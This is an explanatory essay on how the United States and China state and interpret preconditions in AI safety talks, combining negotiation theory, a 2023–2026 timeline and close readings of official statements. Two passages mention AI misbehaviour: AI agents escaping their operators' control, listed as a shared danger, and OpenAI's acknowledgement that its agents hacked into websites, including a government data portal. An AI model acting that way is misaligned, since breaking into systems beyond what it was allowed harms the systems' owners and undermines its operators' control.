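# How states read and answer each other's preconditions in talks on AI safety

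## Preconditions, and the talks on AI between the United States and China

A precondition is something a state says must happen before it will start talks, hold substantive talks, or sign an agreement. Governments set preconditions for ceasefires, trade deals and arms control, and now also for negotiations over AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists shared dangers, including attacks on infrastructure, help for people trying to build biological weapons, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) that escape their operators' control.

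The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, so an agreement that leaves out either one covers much less of the risk. They are also rivals, and China objects to US export controls, which here means limits on selling China advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment and remote computing. When one government proposes to discuss safety, the other usually wants something else settled first.

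### What counts as a precondition

A state that sets a precondition threatens to withhold only its own participation. In a hypothetical example, Beijing would be setting a precondition if it refused to name a delegation to an AI dialogue until Washington suspended its chip rules. Several other kinds of statement sound similar but call for different answers.

An opening demand is what a party asks for once talks have begun, and the party will normally accept less. For example, an American negotiator might ask to inspect Chinese data centres but be willing to settle for written notice of large training runs. A red line is a term that a state will refuse in any deal, though talks can continue for years if nobody insists on that term. President Donald Trump drew one when he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree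 on human control of military SI*.

Linkage makes agreement on one matter depend on another. Beijing might offer to test its models before release if Washington agreed in the same deal to let it buy better chips. A threat goes further than staying away from talks, since the state says it will harm the other side. In November 2026 China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against new American chip restrictions if the two governments could not resolve the dispute, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

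That November dispute illustrates why the labels matter. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued its rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, but President Xi Jinping still met Trump in Shenzhen three days later. An analyst who had read the objection as a precondition for the meeting would have predicted a cancellation. Xi was hosting a regional summit that week, which made a snub awkward, but he could still have declined to see Trump separately. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* shows that the chip dispute continued after the meeting. China could still refuse later to sign something until the US withdraws the rules.

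The categories overlap. A demand for chips is a linkage if both governments settle it in the same text as the safety pledge, and a precondition if one of them must meet it beforehand. The demand is the same in both cases, but the order can determine whether a deal is worth having.

### Positions, interests and the room for a deal

In a negotiation, a party's position is what it says it wants, and its interest is why it wants it. Its reservation point is the worst deal it would accept rather than have no deal. That point depends on its best alternative to a deal, which is the best outcome it can secure if the talks fail. The terms that both parties would accept rather than have no deal, if any exist, make up the zone of possible agreement.

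In a hypothetical negotiation, states A and B are discussing how soon B must tell A about a serious AI incident, such as a Chinese or American AI agent breaking into a foreign network. A's position is that B must give notice within 6 hours, while B's position is 120 hours.

A wants to learn quickly that the intrusion is not an attack. Its intelligence services would work that out on their own in 48 hours, so a promise of later notice is no use to A, and 48 hours is its reservation point. B wants to keep a security flaw private until its engineers have closed it, which takes them a day, so it will not accept a deadline shorter than 24 hours. Any deadline between 24 and 48 hours leaves both states better off than no deal. If A's intelligence services improved and needed only 20 hours, the zone would disappear, even though neither side had changed its stated position.

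Now suppose B also demands that A lift a chip restriction. If each hour counts as one point, a deadline of 36 hours is worth 12 points to A (48 minus 36) and 12 to B (36 minus 24). Lifting the restriction would be worth 20 points to B, and A would lose 15.

- **As a linkage, in one agreement:** A needs a deadline of 33 hours or less to come out no worse than before, and B could go as low as 4 hours. The zone runs from 4 to 33, which is wider than the original one, because B gains more from the chips than A loses.
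- **As a precondition, delivered first:** A spends its 15 points merely to bring B to the table. The talks then open on the old zone of 24 to 48 hours. If they end at 36, A gains 12 points from the deadline and finishes 3 points down overall.

So a state may have good reason to object to the timing of a condition even if it could accept the content. The state that sets the condition may reasonably doubt that a concession promised for later will ever come. The state making the concession also risks more if it can't take the concession back. A government that lifts an export rule can reimpose it, but it can't recall chips that its companies have already shipped.

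The example gives every number, but a real negotiator hears only the positions, and each side has reason to hide or exaggerate its reservation point.

### What states promise, and what it costs them

A commitment constrains a state when it rules out something the state would otherwise have done. The same wording can therefore constrain one government much more than another, and a broad promise can be less constraining than a narrow one with a deadline.

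Washington and Beijing have gone furthest on incident notification, agreeing in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could help with a problem raised by the researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times: if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A government risks almost nothing by opening a channel, but it may risk a good deal by reporting an incident, because it admits a failure and perhaps exposes a weakness. The risk therefore depends on what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify, and who would be at each end of the line. Any definition could already be tested on the case of the American company OpenAI,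 which has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

Cooperation on *testing before release* can be weak, such as an exchange of methods, or strong, such as a duty to test. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in November that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices" for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods gives away a little know-how, whereas a duty to test would delay products, and outside testers would need access to things that companies guard. Gilad Abiri's opinion essay in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the dialogue next take up the stronger form, by discussing what developers must do before they release a system.

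Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, favours mutual exchange on evaluation methods but says China would not accept compliance frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Her view appears in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 newsletter that collected Chinese commentary. She was not stating government policy.

*Human control of weapons* has produced the most quotable promises. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* describes a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A state that never meant to hand that decision to software gives up nothing by agreeing, but it would give something up by restricting AI where it is already useful. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, another commentator in the newsletter, considers a total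 ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had made a much broader agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Following it literally would require a large sacrifice, since armed forces want AI partly for speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. But the agreement requires very little of either government in its current form. No written statement from the talks contained it, and neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes.

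*Limits on development* would require the biggest sacrifices from both countries. The leader would give up part of its lead, and the follower would give up its chance to catch up, or worse, a treaty might lock in the gap. When American AI companies called in September 2026 for a global agreement to slow down the most advanced work, the idea "did not go over well in China", according to KPBS. Trump said the same month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

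In May 2026 Bessent described one further aim, to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. No government wants to arm terrorists, but pursuing this aim would burden companies that publish their models for anyone to download. Cai warned against using security as a reason to restrict open-source models in general.

### The record from Bletchley to Shenzhen

The table starts with the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted in 2023.

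| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Britain; the United States and China both attend |
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi meet at Woodside, California, and agree to government talks on AI |
| 14 May 2024 | American and Chinese officials hold an AI dialogue in Geneva |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI summit in Seoul |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi, in Lima, affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
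| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit in Paris |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit in New Delhi |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump visits China; the two governments agree to open an AI dialogue |
| September 2026, by the 21st | Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead an AI dialogue in New York |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi visits Washington; the leaders agree on the AI dialogue and an incident channel |
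| 16 November 2026 | The United States restricts remote access to certain advanced chips and servers |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 27 November 2026 | Announced date of the next AI dialogue; not confirmed as held |
| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 summit in Florida; still ahead as of 4 December |

Accounts differ over which dialogue was the first. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry described the September session as the first "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". This is accurate but narrower than it sounds, because the Geneva meeting had taken place two years earlier, under Biden. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, which reports the same ministry briefing, names He and Bessent as the leads. They had met by 21 September, when China Daily published *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI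 related issues* (2026). Their session therefore came before the state visit, where the two countries agreed to "establish" a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

The two governments also use different terms when referring to the same talks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that since September the White House has written "super intelligence", or SI, where Chinese statements use "artificial intelligence", and that the White House said both leaders had agreed to the change.

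It is unclear whether a separate round of the dialogue took place in November 2026. Xinhua had announced one for that month, and the Shenzhen summit was a meeting of presidents with AI as one subject among many. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an item on a Taiwanese news site, gave the date as the 27th and said that both governments had confirmed it, but it was published beforehand, and no account of the session from either government is known. Military officials from the two countries did meet that month, in Washington on 2 and 3 November and in Shanghai from the 18th to the 20th. Those meetings were not the AI round. They were working groups on crisis communications and unsafe encounters between the two countries' forces, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

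The G20 summit had added nothing to the record by 4 December, ten days before it opened. Trump and Xi expected to hold their fourth meeting of the year there, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*, a Greek version of an Associated Press report.

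## Establishing what was demanded and who demanded it

A foreign government's condition has usually passed through a translator, a reporter and a headline writer before an analyst hears of it, and any of them can change it without making an obvious mistake. On 9 September 2026, China's commerce ministry issued a single statement about AI. Xinhua covered it in *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), and Bloomberg in *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models*. Both headlines are accurate, but someone who saw only one would misunderstand the statement. So the first step is to find the original text, establish who issued it, and work out from its grammar what depends on what.

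### Which channels can commit a government

None of the statements discussed here is a treaty, so "commit" means only that a government would have to contradict itself in public to back out of what it said. The table ranks each side's channels from most to least authoritative, as a rule of thumb.

| Side | Channel | What it can commit | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Foreign ministry's list of results from a leaders' meeting | The whole government, to the items on the list | The list issued after Xi's visit to Washington |
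| China | Foreign and commerce ministry spokespeople | The government's stated policy in that ministry's field | The statement of 9 September |
| China | Accounts linked to state media | Nobody, since officials can disown a post | Yuyuan Tantian's post of 30 August |
| United States | White House fact sheets and the president's own statements | The executive branch, while the president holds to them | The fact sheet issued after Xi's visit |
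| United States | Treasury secretary and trade representative | The American position in their talks, unless the president overrules them | Remarks to reporters on 20 September |
| United States | Anonymous officials | Nobody | Leaks about who would lead the AI talks |

A readout is a government's published account of a meeting. After Xi's September visit, the Chinese foreign ministry issued an eight-point consensus, which Boursorama's *La Chine et les États-Unis conviennent de lancer un dialogue sur l'IA* summarises from a Reuters report. It included the AI dialogue, tariff cuts and a shared position on Iran. A Chinese official who later wanted to drop the dialogue would be going back on something Xi had personally approved.

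China's foreign and commerce ministries are harder to rank because their relative weight depends on who runs the talks. World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話* reports that the foreign ministry led China's side at the 2024 Geneva meeting, facing the White House's National Security Council and the State Department. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* confirms that the 2026 dialogue is part of the trade consultations headed by He Lifeng and Bessent. The commerce ministry's statements on AI therefore probably count for more than they did two years earlier, as do the US Treasury's.

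Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) says it often signals official policy thinking. Its posts are therefore worth reading closely, but Beijing can let a post stand or ignore it, whichever is convenient.

In Washington the president can overrule everyone below him. On 20 September Bessent, who led the American side of the talks, told reporters that the new forum was "going to be called the US-China AI dialogue", as quoted in CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*. Within a week the White House was calling it something else, so Bessent could not commit his government even to the name.

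Anonymous officials can be well informed. Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report in which five unnamed sources said that Bessent would lead AI talks in September, and he did. Leaks like this help show who will attend and when. But if an anonymous official describes a demand, the government has not yet made it in public and may never do so.

Rank also doesn't help much when one government describes what the other has agreed to. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together. *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relies entirely on Trump's words. His remark is decent evidence of what he was willing to announce, but poor evidence of what Xi accepted. The same would be true of a Chinese spokesperson describing an American concession.

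### The post of 30 August

To English readers of Bloomberg's report, the Yuyuan Tantian post seemed to set a clear precondition. Before any "substantive" discussions with China, Washington would have to prove that its own AI companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules.

Yuyuan Tantian first published *Anthropic得了美国病* ("Anthropic has caught the American disease", 2026) on the messaging platform WeChat. Most of the Chinese text attacks Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. The post accuses the company of monitoring users, lobbying to shape the rules it will have to follow, and wanting to decide for everyone else what counts as safe. It discusses the talks only near the end.

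They state the condition in their last sentence, writing that the two countries might enter substantive discussion only after the United States has proved that safety rules work equally well on its own model companies. The Chinese construction is 只有当…后…才可能, roughly "only after … might". It makes American proof necessary for substantive talks but doesn't guarantee that they would follow.

The writers also don't say, in this sentence or elsewhere in the passage, that China will stay away. A little earlier they say that the negotiations that follow will have no meaning (没有意义) unless the two sides reasonably settle who defines the safety limits of advanced models. But a government can still attend talks that a state-linked account has called meaningless.

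The word "substantive" (实质性) leaves the most room for interpretation. Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold talks between their governments on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) records, and a media account could hardly cancel that agreement. But Chinese officials could meet their American counterparts, exchange views, even set up a hotline, and still maintain that substantive talks had not begun. "Prove" is also vague, because the writers give no standard of proof or deadline and don't say who would judge.

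Bloomberg's mention of audits comes from a different sentence, which is a question. The writers ask whether the United States shouldn't investigate its own companies before asking China to restrict model releases and disclose risks. They suggest it should also publish the purpose, scope and rules of the companies' "identification mechanisms" (识别机制) and accept third-party audits. They don't define "identification mechanisms", but they probably mean software that works out who and where a user is, since they complain earlier that Anthropic's programming tool sends back data on users' location and identity.

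Running the two sentences together changes the demand, though it is defensible because the last one does sum up the passage. In the Chinese, the audit comes before an American request for limits on Chinese models, whereas in the English it comes before any substantive talks and seems to cover much more than identification software. An American official who read only the English might conclude that the precondition for serious talks was absurd.

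Bloomberg also changed the label and the speaker. Yuyuan Tantian's writers call their points "principles" (原则), while Bloomberg calls them "terms" and "conditions". In its headline, Bloomberg describes China as setting the terms, although the article names the Yuyuan Tantian account in its second paragraph.

Bloomberg's English report omits what is probably the most useful sentence in the post for a negotiator. In it, the writers say that the two sides can jointly test and jointly limit capabilities that could really cause serious damage (共同测试、共同限制). Bloomberg quotes the nearby demand that all parties draw the line between security threats and competition together, but not this offer of what China might do once they had drawn it.

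No American text answers this demand. Bloomberg had no immediate reply from the State Department, so its report doesn't show whether Washington read the post as a condition. The account posted about Anthropic again on 19 September, the day before the New York talks. *玉渊谭天：3年13次修改用户隐私协议 Anthropic将全球用户数据交给美情报机构* (2026), the version carried by Yicai, goes through 13 revisions of the company's privacy policy and accuses it of passing user data to American intelligence, but states no condition for talks. That doesn't withdraw the earlier condition, but an analyst tracking the demand should note that the same account had a good opportunity to repeat it and didn't.

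### The commerce ministry's statement of 9 September

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, which can be a cheap way to copy some of the second model's abilities. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese developers, among them DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models "at an industrial scale". China's commerce ministry replied the next day.

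The Chinese wording of this text is easy to check because National Business Daily's *商务部新闻发言人就美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告答记者问* (2026) reprints the full question and answer from the ministry's press office. Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026) has the same wording in the key paragraph. The ministry spends most of its answer rejecting the accusation. It argues that distillation is common practice and that American companies distill Chinese models too.

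In the last paragraph, the ministry recalls that the two leaders have agreed to an AI dialogue and says China is willing to hold constructive and professional discussions on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. But if (但如果) the United States acts to contain and suppress Chinese AI companies in the name of fighting distillation, the ministry says, China will resolutely take countermeasures.

The countermeasures therefore depend on American action, but the talks have no conditions, except perhaps "equality and mutual benefit". Beijing could later accuse Washington of violating that principle, but it doesn't require any particular act before the talks. In the terms used for the November chip dispute, this is a threat attached to an offer rather than a precondition.

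Several words leave the ministry room:

- **"Action" (行动).** The American agencies had already published their accusations, and the ministry answered them with a protest. Accusations alone apparently did not count as action. Sanctions presumably would.
- **"In the name of" (以…为名).** The trigger depends on American motives, and Beijing would be the one to judge them.
- **"Measures" (措施).** The verb is about as firm as official Chinese gets, since 必将 means "will certainly". But the ministry does not say what it will certainly do, and a small step would keep its word.

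Xinhua's English report includes the offer and the threat without the "but" that connects them, so they read as separate remarks. It also omits the last sentence of the Chinese, in which the ministry hopes that the two countries will manage risks through dialogue. The full bilingual text in China's Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) keeps both the "but" and the last sentence. The importance of the "but" is debatable. It may lead a reader to suspect that American sanctions would put the talks at risk, though the ministry does not say so in either language, and the only way to find out would be to ask the ministry.

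The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, a summary by lawyers, makes a different mistake. It says China threatens countermeasures if the United States uses "anti-distillation rhetoric" as a pretext for suppression, replacing "action" with "rhetoric". The sentence can still be read correctly, but a hurried reader could conclude that one more American accusation would trigger retaliation. The article includes a full translation further down.

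Earlier statements by the same speaker help to show whether a threat is growing or shrinking. China's Ministry of Commerce had already responded to American officials' talk of sanctions in *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*. ICTbusiness' *China Responds to US AI Sanctions Threat* gives the trigger then as any American action that "materially harms China's interests". The September trigger is narrower, since it concerns action against AI companies over distillation. ICTbusiness is a minor English-language outlet, so anyone relying on this comparison would first need to check the Chinese text of both statements.

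Washington had set no condition that the ministry could have been answering. The National Law Review says the American advisory on distillation named companies and recommended defences against them. Its description of the advisory does not mention the dialogue.

### The American remarks of 20 September

Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met He Lifeng in New York for about eight hours on 20 September. Greer said afterwards that American export controls had not been on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

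Greer was describing one agenda on one day. His remark contains no "if" or "unless", so it states no condition. It is not evidence that Beijing had given up a demand for chips or that Washington had just refused one, though readers who expect such a demand or refusal may take it that way.

Greer's remark is limited by the phrase "when discussing AI". The delegations also spent part of the day on trade and investment, and chips could have come up then without making the remark false. A headline that shortened it to "chip controls off the table" would have turned a description of one conversation into a policy. The Business Times paraphrases the remark, so even the limiting phrase may not be Greer's own, and anyone basing an argument on it should first look for a recording or transcript.

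Greer is responsible for trade negotiations, while the Commerce Department writes the chip rules. So he could report what the delegations had discussed, but he could not promise that the rules would stay as they were, and the Commerce Department tightened them in November.

The Chinese readout, which China Daily took from Xinhua, has one sentence on AI: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." It does not mention chips or Bessent's main news, which was that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents involving AI.

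China's omission on 20 September showed only that it had not yet committed itself in public, not that it had refused. Six days later, after the leaders had met, China announced that it had agreed to a channel for AI incidents. Beijing may have wanted Xi to be the one to approve it. China's silence on chips likewise neither confirms nor contradicts Greer's account of the agenda.

### Two readouts of one summit

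After Trump and Xi met in September, each government published its own text on AI rather than a joint one. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua reported the Chinese version on 26 September.

| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
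| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | In November; in the commerce ministry's version, before the end of November |
| Incidents | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents |

Apart from the name, the two versions are so close that officials probably worked out most of the language together. That makes the difference in the name look deliberate.

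Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence". An unnamed Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The reply treated the term as the American side's own. The spokesperson added that all parties could discuss the question and seek consensus, which would be odd if the leaders had already reached one, as the White House claimed. Two days later a named spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, still referred to an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). So China had not adopted the American term, though it had avoided calling Trump wrong.

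English-language coverage could easily obscure which country a name came from. The headline of Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, uses the American name for a dialogue that both countries agreed to. Only the quotation marks suggest that the name might be one country's.

Trump says "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", which suggests that he wants a new word for the same technology. In that case, the name may not matter. But "superintelligence" normally means a system far more capable than any human. If American officials ever used it in that sense, an "SI incident" could exclude most of what goes wrong with present systems, whereas an "AI-related incident" could be almost anything. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has publicly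 set a threshold for reporting.

Each side also leaves out something that the other mentions. Bessent expected the November session to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions, but EconoTimes notes that China's public summary lists neither. An American official who treated those as agreed topics would be relying on the American account alone. The commerce ministry says the dialogue belongs to the trade consultations, but the fact sheet's passage on the dialogue, as The Korea Times quotes it, does not mention this. That could matter a good deal if Beijing later wanted to link AI safety to chips, since the same two people would be handling both.

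Neither version sets a condition for the next meeting. Xinhua's report of the agreement does not mention the proof that Yuyuan Tantian wanted from Washington or the dispute over distillation.

Matching words need as much checking as different ones. After the Beijing summit in May, both governments spoke of "strategic stability". Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two readouts and found that they meant different things by it, with the White House presenting a package of practical deals and Beijing presenting a doctrine. The White House also changed its wording. In May it based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity", and in September on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", the same three words that Guo used. Somebody had negotiated over "respect", or at least had decided to accept it, and a reader would notice the addition only by comparing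 the September text with the one from May.

### Questions to ask of a stated condition

- Where is the original, and in which language? If only a paraphrase is available, does the argument depend on its exact words?
- Who issued it, and could someone more senior contradict it tomorrow?
- What is waiting on the condition: attendance, substantive talks, a signature, or retaliation?
- Has the speaker said that the state will stay away, or only that talks would be pointless?
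- If the other side complied in full, what would the speaker have promised to do next?
- Which words have no definition, and who would decide what they mean?
- Has the same speaker, or a more senior one, since repeated the condition, narrowed it or left it out?
- What does the other government's account leave out, and has that government had a reason to wait before announcing it?

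## Judging whether a condition is meant

An analyst can know exactly what a state has demanded and still not know whether it will act on the demand. Suppose Beijing announces that it won't discuss AI safety until Washington withdraws a chip rule, or Washington announces that it won't until Chinese developers stop distilling American models. A firm state would stay away if its demand weren't met, while a flexible state would make the same announcement and come anyway. The other government needs some view of which kind it is facing, because it would concede needlessly by giving way to a flexible state and lose the talks by holding out against a firm one.

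### Why talk alone may tell a rival nothing

In game theory, cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making. A flexible state might win a concession it didn't need by passing for a firm one, so it has good reason to say whatever a firm state would say. The listener knows this and ignores such statements from both. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, describes a 1995 model by the political scientist James Fearon in which an adversary learns nothing from the size of a demand that is cheap talk.

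Officials can generally take each other's word when nobody gains by lying, such as when they are arranging a phone call and say when they are free. But a message saying that an AI agent broke into a foreign network by accident has the same weakness as a stated precondition, because a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message.

How far a statement should change the listener's mind depends on how often flexible states make it. Imagine 100 states in the same position, of which 30 are firm. If firm states announce the condition 90% of the time, 27 of them do so. If flexible states announce it 60% of the time, so do 42 of the other 70. The listener has then heard 69 announcements, 27 of them from firm states, which puts the probability that any one speaker is firm at 39%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure:

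(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.39

Now suppose the announcement has enough of a downside that only 10% of flexible states are willing to make it. Then 7 flexible states make it along with the 27 firm ones, and the probability that a state making it is firm rises to 79%.

| Share of flexible states that announce the condition | Probability of a firm state after an announcement | Probability of a firm state after silence |
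|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 39% | 10% |
| 10% | 79% | 5% |

The announcement in the top row doesn't help the listener judge whether a state is firm, although 90% of firm states make it. An analyst who asks only whether a firm state would say this will therefore learn nothing. The starting estimate also matters. If only 10 of the 100 states were firm, the listener would put the chance that a state is firm at just 50% even after the costly announcement.

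The record of AI preconditions is too short to supply such percentages, so an analyst has to guess them from the channel and the circumstances. Beijing gave up almost nothing with the Yuyuan Tantian post of 30 August, which puts the post near the top of the table. Repeating a condition adds less evidence than it seems to. If every flexible state that announces a condition once would willingly repeat it, the listener learns nothing new from the second announcement.

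### Making a threat expensive

The obvious way for a state to show that it means a condition is to do something that would be too damaging for a state willing to drop it. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces one version of this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that a state could make its commitments more believable by making them hard to break.

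In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) compares two ways for leaders to signal how much their state values something. In his game, the defender knows this value but the challenger doesn't. The defender chooses how strong a signal to send, the challenger decides whether to press, and if it does, the defender fights or gives way. Leaders can tie their hands by creating a penalty that applies only if they back down, usually imposed by a domestic audience, or they can sink costs by spending money at the start, for instance on mobilising troops.

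Suppose a successful bluff is worth 10 to a flexible state and works half the time, so bluffing is worth 5 on average. If the leader would lose 15 at home by retreating, bluffing loses 2.5 on average (half of 10 minus half of 15) and is no longer attractive. A firm state loses nothing by making the same commitment, because it never retreats. To get the same effect by sinking costs, it would have to spend more than 5 up front, and it wouldn't get the money back.

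Fearon finds that leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war, because a leader who has made retreat painful may be unable to back down if the other side won't yield either. He also finds that in equilibrium leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. When leaders who mean a commitment lose nothing by committing, they commit as strongly as they can. A half-hearted commitment therefore looks weak, and a bluffer would have to risk the full penalty for backing down. Fearon treats this result as a puzzle because real leaders do sometimes bluff, so the 10% in the example above is more realistic than zero.

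Some evidence suggests that politicians read signals roughly as Fearon supposes. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and found that both kinds of signal affected how members judged resolve, as they did for the public. A survey can't show what the same politicians would conclude in a crisis, when they would also have intelligence reports and colleagues' arguments to consider.

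Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008) raise a more damaging objection in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*. They point out that the earlier signalling models treat the disputed good as indivisible, so that a state gets all of it or none. If the parties can divide it, a public commitment also raises the minimum the leader can accept, which forces the other side to make a better offer.

Suppose one state holds 100 units of something and a fight is worth 30 to it, so it would give up as many as 70 to avoid one. Its rival will settle for 20 if its resolve is low but needs 50 if its resolve is high. The rival will accept an offer of 50 in either case, which leaves the holder with 50. An offer of 20 leaves the holder with 80 if the rival's resolve is low but leads to a fight if it is high. The low offer gives the holder a better outcome on average if the chance of high resolve is below 60%.

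If both kinds of rival publicly commit to getting at least 40, the low offer has to rise to 40, and the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of high resolve is below 33%. A holder who puts that chance at 45% would have offered 20 without the commitment but now offers 50. The commitment prevents a fight without revealing which kind of rival the holder faces, since both kinds make it. In Tarar and Leventoğlu's model, a highly resolved state can distinguish itself only by committing to so much that no deal is possible.

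This objection applies to most conditions about chips, because access to them is divisible: Washington can license some chips and not others, or limit quantities. A leader who publicly demands better chips before signing a safety agreement may have been flexible before making the demand and firm afterwards. An analyst who then concludes that the state needed the chips would correctly predict that it will hold firm, but would be wrong about why.

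### When costless words still carry information

A state's statement can be believable even if a bluff would bring no immediate penalty, because being caught bluffing would hurt the state's credibility in later disputes. The political scientist Anne Sartori made this argument in work published in 2002 and 2005. In her account, states expect to deal with each other repeatedly, and in each dispute a state knows how much it cares about the issue but its rival doesn't. If the rival catches it bluffing, its statements are less credible for some time afterwards. A state therefore has a reason to admit that it cares little about minor issues, so that others will believe it about major ones.

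Sartori's argument depends on other states being able to detect a bluff. A government that publicly drops a clear condition has plainly bluffed or changed its mind, but a vague condition leaves no such evidence. Because the Yuyuan Tantian post left "substantive" undefined, nobody can show that the New York talks three weeks later contradicted it. Trump's position is similarly vague. He opposes "globalist" regulation of AI but has also said that he and Xi will draw up safety rules together, which is inconsistent only if rules made by two countries count as globalist. Sartori's mechanism is also weaker when a state cares enough about the present issue to sacrifice its reputation for it, or when a new leader doesn't expect to be held responsible for a predecessor's promises.

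Trager finds that the size of a demand conveys information, even if the two states never meet again. His game has a Signaler and a Target, each with low, medium or high resolve, and neither knows the other's. The Signaler sends a message, which doesn't itself lower its payoff. The Target then offers a small, medium or large concession, and the Signaler accepts it or goes to war. In talks on AI, the Signaler's alternative to accepting is to stay away from the talks.

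A moderately resolved Signaler might value a full concession at 100, a compromise at 60 and walking away at 20. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the Target would concede everything if pressed, a 50% chance that the Target would go no further than the compromise, and a 30% chance that the Target would offer neither. This Signaler asks for the compromise, which is worth 48 on average (70% of 60 plus 30% of 20). Demanding everything is worth 36 (20% of 100 plus 80% of 20), because a Target that believes the Signaler will accept nothing less has no reason to offer the compromise.

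A highly resolved Signaler would walk away from the compromise, and gets 20 by asking for the compromise and 36 by demanding everything. Only this type makes the maximal demand, so the Target can believe it. The moderate type accepts looking weaker because it has a decent chance of getting the 60.

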